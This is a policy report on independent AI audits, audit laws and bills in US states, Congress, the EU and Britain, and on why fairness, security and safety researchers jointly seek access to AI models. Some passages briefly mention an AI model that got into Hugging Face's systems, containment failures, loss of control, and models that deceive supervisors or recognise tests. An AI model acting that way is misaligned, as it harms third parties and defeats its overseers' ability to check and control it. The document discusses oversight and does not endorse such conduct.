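Affected people could help choose an audit's questions before it starts and respond to the results afterwards, without seeing any secrets. Somebody has to decide which harms the money is spent investigating. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports CDT's warning that most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. CDT also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors, and of industry influence over assessors. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) refers to eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It also notes that there is little agreement on which risks matter most, so a fund that paid only for developers' preferred tests would effectively settle that disagreement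 in their favor.

### Do audits make bad systems respectable?

Some critics think even a well-paid, independent auditor can do harm. In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), the research institute AI Now argued that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. Technical audits tend to treat bias as a defect that engineers can fix, even when the harm comes from how an institution uses the system. They can also put the burden of proving harm on people with few resources.

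An audit of face recognition software, for example, may find that it often misidentifies darker-skinned women, and the company may fix the problem. If the police use the software to follow protesters, they can then follow those women more accurately. Anyone who objected to the surveillance itself has gained nothing, and the company can advertise a successful audit. People who think nobody should yet build more powerful frontier models could make the same complaint about a report that approves a developer's safeguards.

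The case for audits is that campaigners and regulators need evidence to get a system withdrawn. Twitter, for example, largely dropped its photo-cropping software after tests for bias. Without audits, companies would still release their products, and the public would know less about them. This is a good reason to keep auditing, but it doesn't show that audits are enough. Bogen said in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast. The regulator of the Gujarat plants could cut off their electricity, while most AI assessors can only publish a report.

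Gujarat's auditors also measured how much a factory polluted, not whether the city should have it. An AI audit has the same limit unless somebody asks the auditor a broader question. A city considering face recognition could first decide whether it wants the police to have such a tool. If so, it could hire the auditor itself before signing the contract, and agree not to buy the software if the software fails the audit.

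## What laws and government agreements have granted

By December 2026, Illinois required large AI developers to hire independent auditors, and six companies had each promised the White House to hire one by the end of the year. People who test chatbots without an invitation had won much less. The European Union had come closest to granting both demands, but its ban on retaliation covered only evaluators whom developers had selected.

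The table shows whether each measure requires or supports audits and whether it protects uninvited researchers. "None reported" means that no such protection appears in published summaries.

| Measure | Status | Audits | Uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Not required | No, though it protects some employees who report dangers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Required every year | None reported |
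| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | Orders a study of licensing auditors | None reported |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Supported but voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Regulates the auditors | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee since July 23, 2026 | Required every year, with extra checks on the largest developers | No |
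| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by December 4, 2026 | Uses independent assessors | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by December 4, 2026 | Uses independent assessors | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline November 19, 2026; now a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies | None reported |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Promised; auditor due by December 31 | None reported |
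| EU code of practice | Published July 10, 2025 | Outside evaluation expected, with exceptions | Only those the developer accepts |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted access since October 29, 2025 | A separate article requires yearly audits of large platforms | A right to platform data, for those who qualify |
| UK Computer Misuse Act defense | Plan announced December 2025 | No | Planned, for security research |

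### Illinois requires audits and California prepares for them

Illinois went furthest among the states when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Pritzker said that states had to protect people because the federal government was "unwilling to step in" (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

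The law requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. The plan covers catastrophic risk, so a developer could pass its audit even if its chatbot told women to seek lower salaries than men.

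Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

California started by requiring disclosure. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but makes them publish evidence about those practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, broadly supports this approach but says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

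SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognizes as competent to assess AI. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how IVOs should apply and what qualifies them.

Developers get one modest incentive to take part. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency's working groups, which help write the standards, must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can consult labor and civil-society groups "as appropriate", so civil-rights organizations may be consulted but are not guaranteed a place.

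AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, and the public will be able to report auditors' misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one safeguard before enacting the bill. An early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

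A compulsory register is probably not a threat to people such as Joy Buolamwini, who tested face software without anyone's approval. SB 813, the companion law, defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition doesn't cover sending photographs to a public service and counting the errors.

Neither law helps outside researchers. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from punishing their own employees for whistleblowing, but it has no comparable rule for developers that close an outside researcher's account.

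### The FRONTIER Act protects the auditor

Congress began with a much larger proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the draft built on the audit requirement in the Illinois bill. It also protected whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

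The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had no section on whistleblowers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the House sent the bill to committee on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of examination. A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan was good enough. Brundage and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between checking a company's claims and judging its practices.

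The IVO would have powers that METR lacked at Anthropic:

- The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models it uses only in-house.
- The IVO would report at least every six months, and the Commerce Department would get each report at the same time as the developer.
- The report would have to describe any material limit on what the IVO could see.
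- Federal and some state officials could challenge a redaction they thought too broad.
- A developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one that lasted a year.

The developer would still choose and pay the IVO, which was the main problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors. The bill partly offsets this because an IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

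The standard is less convincing. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to weigh a faster cure for a disease against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent assessors could easily disagree.

The bill's legal protection for people who assess AI goes to the licensed IVOs. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues had warned against protection that leaves nobody liable for harm. Victims could presumably still sue the developer, but this immunity is much broader than anything the 2024 letter requested for researchers. However, it covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it wouldn't help an IVO whose client sued it for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

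Under the bill, an uninvited researcher, like any member of the public, could confidentially tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident", such as a developer losing control of a model. The department would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. Nothing in the bill would stop a developer from suing the researcher or closing the researcher's account.

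Many harms would fall outside the bill. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. If a chatbot told hundreds of parents the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm would not qualify, because the injuries would come from separate conversations and bad medical advice isn't on the list.

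### What would happen to state laws?

The July bill would also stop states from requiring their own audits of developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act as targets. States could still apply civil-rights law to companies that use AI, so New York City's audits of hiring tools would probably survive.

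The bill might block state laws that protect researchers. It bars states from placing new duties on developers concerning outside evaluation of catastrophic risks, and a state law that stopped developers from banning people who test for those risks could count as imposing one. A law that protected only people who test for bias would be safer, because the bill doesn't cover bias. Congress could therefore make it harder for states to protect safety researchers while providing no federal protection.

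Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. One was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not formally joined.

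The three proposals differ on who should examine the models. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both use IVOs, although MONITOR would also require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before they are used, even internally. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19.

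There is a good case for using government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that barely exists yet. The team would need enough staff to keep up with every release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin for 18 months.

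Hashim and colleagues are enthusiastic about the three proposals and describe new powers to test, license and block models. They don't mention protection for uninvited researchers in any of the proposals.

### An accord that is "morally binding"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider hired by the company assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees the other three layers.

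The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to deadlines in early December after meeting the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies finish the standards they will be audited against. No deadline applies to completing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

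The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A moral duty may influence companies that want the president's goodwill, but it gives an auditor no way to obtain a record the company won't share.

Even so, this is the first time all six companies have publicly accepted the principle, and Mascellino reports that the accord includes the possibility of eventually making these measures law. Legislators can now ask why a company would object to being legally required to do what it has already promised.

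### Europe forbids retaliation against some evaluators

Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) described outside assessment as probably the most contentious subject during the code's drafting. The paper noted that the EU already required outside checks on syringes and boilers, and proposed making outside assessment the default for AI models. A developer would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified.

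The final code came fairly close to this. Developers of the most capable models agree to have independent outsiders evaluate those models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. After a model's release, the developer gives some independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

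The code gives these evaluators protections very similar to both parts of what the 2024 letter requested. Developers promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

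This is better protection than any American measure in the table offers, but it doesn't cover outside researchers who only have an ordinary account. Developers publish the criteria for choosing evaluators and decide who meets them. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so Reid Southen's work on copied images would have fit poorly. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025. The European Commission has only had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, so it isn't yet clear what would happen to a company that banned an evaluator.

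### A right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further for researchers who study social media. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and gives researchers two routes:

- **Public data:** Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for access to what it already makes public.
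- **Internal data:** Researchers attached to a research organization can apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then orders the platform to provide the data. This route opened on October 29, 2025.

In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks", which include threats to fundamental rights, so a study of discrimination can qualify. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. Unlike the Knight Institute's American bill, Article 40 favors researchers backed by an institution.

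The Commission has enforced the rule on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for three failures, including denying researchers access to public data. The fine was based partly on a clause in X's terms of service that forbade eligible researchers to scrape public posts. X had based its lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate on the same kind of clause.

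Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from large online platforms and search engines. It generally doesn't help people who test language models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because they mainly need permission to ask prohibited questions without losing their accounts.

### Britain plans a defense for security researchers

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime and provides no general defense for people who look for flaws in good faith. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was working on a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards.

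A defense written into law would be harder to withdraw than the US Justice Department's 2022 policy. But if it covered only security vulnerabilities, it would leave research into bias unprotected, as the policy does, and it wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

### Why developers came to support audits

In 2023 OpenAI told NTIA that it preferred voluntary commitments on testing before release. On September 15, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment. Anthropic had already asked NTIA for mandatory tests in 2023.

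A federal law is attractive partly because it could replace several state laws. Many in the industry wanted to avoid "a complicated patchwork of regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promised developers "clear rules of the road" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill still overrode state audit laws when Lehane spoke, but Trahan's revision doesn't. Companies' response to the revision could therefore show whether they want the audits even without relief from state laws.

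Competition is another reason to require audits. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it argued that without shared rules, developers might cut back their safety work to keep up with rivals. Requiring every developer to undergo an audit avoids putting the careful ones at a disadvantage.

Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The containment failures that followed in the summer also made companies' own assurances less persuasive, giving them good reason to want outside confirmation that their controls work. Fathom describes the FRONTIER Act as designed to earn public trust.

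Critics suspect a commercial motive. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage. A costly legal duty can hurt small competitors more than large ones.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address part of this criticism, because a startup that has spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would not need an audit. Audits would burden companies just above the threshold most. If an audit cost $10 million a year, three years of audits would equal 3% of the AI spending of a company that had just qualified. For a company that spent $10 billion over the same period, the share would be 0.3%, although it would also have to pay an IVO. This gives the largest developers an advantage, but it seems too small to be their main reason for supporting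 the bill.

Smaller businesses also objected to the California register. At a legislative hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors still lacked objective standards, Citizen Portal reports. Industry had made much the same argument to NTIA three years earlier. The argument is weaker now that SB 813 requires the state to identify such standards.

### Why protection for researchers has fallen behind

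Audits have advanced much further than legal protection for outside researchers. The most likely reason is that developers can accept an audit without giving up much control. Under most of these measures, they choose the auditor, impose security rules and redact the published report. A safe harbor would require them to tolerate researchers they haven't chosen, including their harshest critics and people with ties to competitors, and to give up their quickest way of stopping those researchers.

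Audits also have backers who gain from them. Accounting firms and specialist assessors can sell audits, and groups have formed to promote the market. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it. No one earns a fee when an outside researcher is protected from losing an account, although HackerOne has some commercial interest in a safe harbor.

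The year's alarming incidents also gave legislators a reason to favor audits, because the incidents began inside the companies. Supporters of a safe harbor had no famous lawsuit by an AI company against an academic to cite. Their proposal also protects research into bias, which the Trump administration has removed from its priorities, while an audit law can be limited to weapons, hacking and loss of control.

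A safe harbor is also legally complicated, because the threats to researchers come from federal law, state law and contracts, and states can't change federal law. But contracts are mostly governed by state law, so California could forbid developers to enforce their terms of service against researchers who follow published disclosure rules, or to close those researchers' accounts. It passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, and neither includes such a rule.

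## Why groups that disagree about risk agree about access

Fairness researchers, security researchers and safety organizations asked for the same access, though they could easily have competed for lawmakers' limited attention and auditors' limited time. Someone who thinks biased hiring matters more than rogue AI agents, for example, has a reason to want both spent on hiring. Four things might explain the agreement: the groups all lack information that developers hold, they can ask for access without ranking the risks, they face the same companies and contracts, and a few people write the joint texts. All four could be true, but they predict different things about who joins.

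### Everyone expects the files to prove them right

People with very different worries object to developers' secrecy. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* lists "asymmetric control over information" among the ways the AI industry hoards power. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that a security failure in an unreleased model could spread to the models it helps build, and that third-party auditors can't see the danger. It contrasts this danger with "more visible concerns" such as chatbots and deepfakes, a ranking many fairness researchers would reject.

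People who disagree may still want the same files opened, because each can reasonably expect the evidence to persuade the other. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a developer's internal model would deceive its supervisors, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. An audit would give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever of them is right. By the rules of probability, a bad result should raise Ben's estimate from 20% to 69%, and a clean one should lower it to 3%. Ana thinks a bad result has a 74% chance, so she expects Ben to end up, on average, at

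0.74 × 69% + 0.26 × 3% ≈ 52%.

By the same reasoning, Ben expects Ana to come down from 80% to about 48%. Both would vote for the audit. A developer confident in its safeguards should want it too, unless it is worried about its trade secrets.

If this is why the groups agree, a group should lose interest in a campaign once it can get the information some other way. The 2024 letter is consistent with this, since METR and Apollo Research could negotiate private access and nobody from either organization co-wrote the letter's supporting paper. But unlike Ana and Ben, who want the same test, fairness researchers and safety organizations mostly need different evidence, so the groups agree more about who is withholding information than about which information they need.

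### An agreement that leaves out the reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1995) argued that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges might agree that a city can't ban a certain march, one because she values free speech and the other because he distrusts the city's officials. Sunstein thought such agreements helped keep societies stable and let diverse people show one another respect.

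The draft safe harbor fits this closely. A promise not to sue under copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks is a very specific demand, and people can support it whether they want to study bias, jailbreaks or copied images. But supporters of the copyright exemption made their language less specific when they replaced "alignment" with "trustworthiness".

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also described how agreeing on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law" helps people write a constitution while they still disagree about what the phrases require. "Independent audits" is a similar phrase. It is easy to support until somebody has to decide what the auditor will do. Suppose an auditor has 100 working days at a developer. A safety organization might want 90 of them for deception and weapons, and a fairness researcher might want 60 for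 discrimination. Even after years of campaigning together, they would have to rank the risks to divide the 100 days.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended Sunstein's approach to AI policy researchers, whom they saw as split between near-term and long-term concerns. They thought it suited urgent problems where nobody was likely to settle the underlying argument soon. They also thought policymakers would listen more to a united community than to a set of interest groups, and gave three historical examples:

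- Nanotechnology researchers quarreled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence.
- Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA.
- Scientists who jointly opposed missile defenses helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them.

Three selected cases can't show how often unity works. Stix and Maas also suggested questions that both camps could study, including whether publicly naming a flawed product makes the company fix it. *Actionable Auditing* had already provided some evidence on that question for facial analysis software.

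Groups that agree on a policy without settling their underlying argument may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break without warning. Acting early on one policy may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. And a careless agreement may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", instead of a policy that names the tests a product must pass.

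By that standard, the safe harbor is the better agreement because it comes with draft legal terms, although it has less visible support from safety organizations. The demand for audits has wider support, but its supporters have agreed on much less of what it should include.

### The same contract, but not the same opponent

The terms of service for ordinary accounts apply to the groups in much the same way. When they announced the 2024 letter, Longpre and colleagues said the terms often prohibited research on subjects including misuse, bias and copyright.

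Developers' restrictions can also affect people who aren't testing a model. After one of OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models but wasn't allowed to, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

If shared contracts explain the alliance, people with ordinary accounts should join and people with their own agreements should mostly stay away. That prediction fits the safe-harbor paper's author list better than any shared view of risk does. Reid Southen, for instance, was an artist who had lost his accounts when he joined. But shared contracts can't explain the demand for audits of unreleased models.

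The groups only partly share an opponent. AI Now Institute wants advocates to target the AI industry as a key actor working against the public's interests, while METR has staff working inside Anthropic. Both can support the same demand, but they will probably react differently if a company offers to meet only part of it.

### A few people who know everybody

If a handful of people are responsible for the joint texts, the same names should recur while the wider research communities have little contact with each other. The names do recur. Eight people wrote the blog post announcing the 2024 letter, and five of them, including Longpre, Kapoor and Bommasani, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025.

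In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) criticize that report for largely neglecting bias and fairness. If they are right, having authors from both fields doesn't guarantee that a report will give much space to both fields' concerns.

Their own study measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

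A co-authorship study found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. It also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random.

The finding that seems to show that a few people are important is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. But with random labels the figure was still 52.9%, because well-connected people lie on most routes in a network like this. The camps are also less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists. Co-authorship is also an incomplete measure of cooperation, since two people who never write a conference paper together may still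 sign the same letter.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, treated the other field. An AI model scored how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach.

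The label "disengaged" sounds worse than it is, because a paper on hiring software doesn't need to discuss runaway AI. The scoring was also difficult, and the researchers' scores agreed only modestly with the model's until they read its explanations and revised some of their own.

Both fields worry about weak governance and poor transparency, and both develop ways to assess AI systems. But none of the 59 papers that connected the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. Researchers seem to agree more easily on how to oversee AI than on how to build it, which makes access a natural point of agreement.

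Neither study treats security researchers as a separate group. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the researcher saw a "yawning divide" between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Well-connected authors can draft a text that spans such divides, but their involvement alone doesn't explain why hundreds of other people sign it.

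### A civil-liberties group looks inside the labs

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, is best known for its work on voting, the courts and government power. In October 2026 it published a brief on AI models that the public can't use. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argued that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

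Apollo Research had used the same phrase 18 months earlier. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would first run inside the companies that built them. Charlotte Stix, the lead author, had recommended Sunstein's approach in 2021.

The summer's incidents probably did more than Apollo's paper to bring in new groups. In its *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack and consider independent oversight of how companies develop and test frontier models. It complained that companies were running consequential tests without enforceable standards, and wanted Congress to ensure that the public didn't bear most of the risk. Three days before Toh's brief appeared, Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reported a warning from two AI researchers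 that companies often had no safeguards for internal use.

None of this requires believing that AI might kill everyone. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote Toh and want policymakers to oversee AI development because badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks before the models were released. Yet they call the summer's coverage of human extinction a "distracting media frenzy". They also quote Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Like Sunstein's judges, they and Cotra could support inspecting the same laboratory for different reasons.

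The Brennan brief is good evidence that concern about internal models has spread beyond safety organizations, but weaker evidence of an alliance over access. A company could adopt stronger safeguards without giving independent auditors access or protecting people who test its chatbot uninvited.

### Is there really an alliance?

A skeptic could say there is not much of an alliance to explain. Most of the safe-harbor paper's authors were academics. Joy Buolamwini, Adam Gleave and others signed the September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators only as individuals. ARVA's endorsement of the 2024 letter is an exception, but Blili-Hamelin, who wrote the endorsement with colleagues, had also helped write the letter. Most of the organizations that answered NTIA in 2023 filed separately.

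Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how groups can present a united front to regulators by dividing up the work and avoiding their disagreements, and much of the record fits this description. But a personal signature is still some evidence of an organization's views, especially when the signer is as senior as Buolamwini or Gleave, who are unlikely to campaign against their own organizations' positions.

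The skeptic might also expect the groups to stay united only while companies refuse access, since it is easier to agree on demanding access than on who should get it first. Anthropic partly tested this when it gave METR access in March 2026. Fairness researchers and METR staff still signed the same letter six months later, but the legal protection in that letter left out people with ordinary accounts. Access for a few organizations seems to have shifted the shared demands toward what invited assessors need.

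### What they will argue about once audits begin

The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so the groups may soon have to settle questions they have so far avoided. Each explanation points to a different argument:

| Why the groups agree | What they would argue about |
|---|---|
| Each expects the evidence to prove it right | What a result means. If a model passes 300 trials, one side may call it safe and the other may say it recognized the test |
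| Nobody has had to rank the risks | How to divide the auditor's 100 days, and whether discrimination gets any of them |
| They face the same contracts | Whether to accept an exception that protects jailbreak research but not tests for bias |
| A few people write the joint texts | Whether organizations that never debated the details are bound by them |
| Companies have refused most of them access | Whether those already inside should risk their position for those still outside |

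The groups already disagree about which risks should come first. The Illinois audits are limited to catastrophic risks, while the Center for Democracy & Technology is worried about civil rights. This suggests that support for audits depended heavily on not specifying what they would cover. The missing information gave each group a reason to want audits, but no way to decide what an auditor should examine first.

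Shared contracts explain more of the support for a safe harbor, and that agreement may hold up better even though fewer organizations have joined it. The groups would still argue about weapons tests, but they would have little to compete over in most research. A bias researcher can keep a ChatGPT account without taking anything from a bug hunter, whereas time an auditor spends testing for deception can't be spent testing for discrimination.
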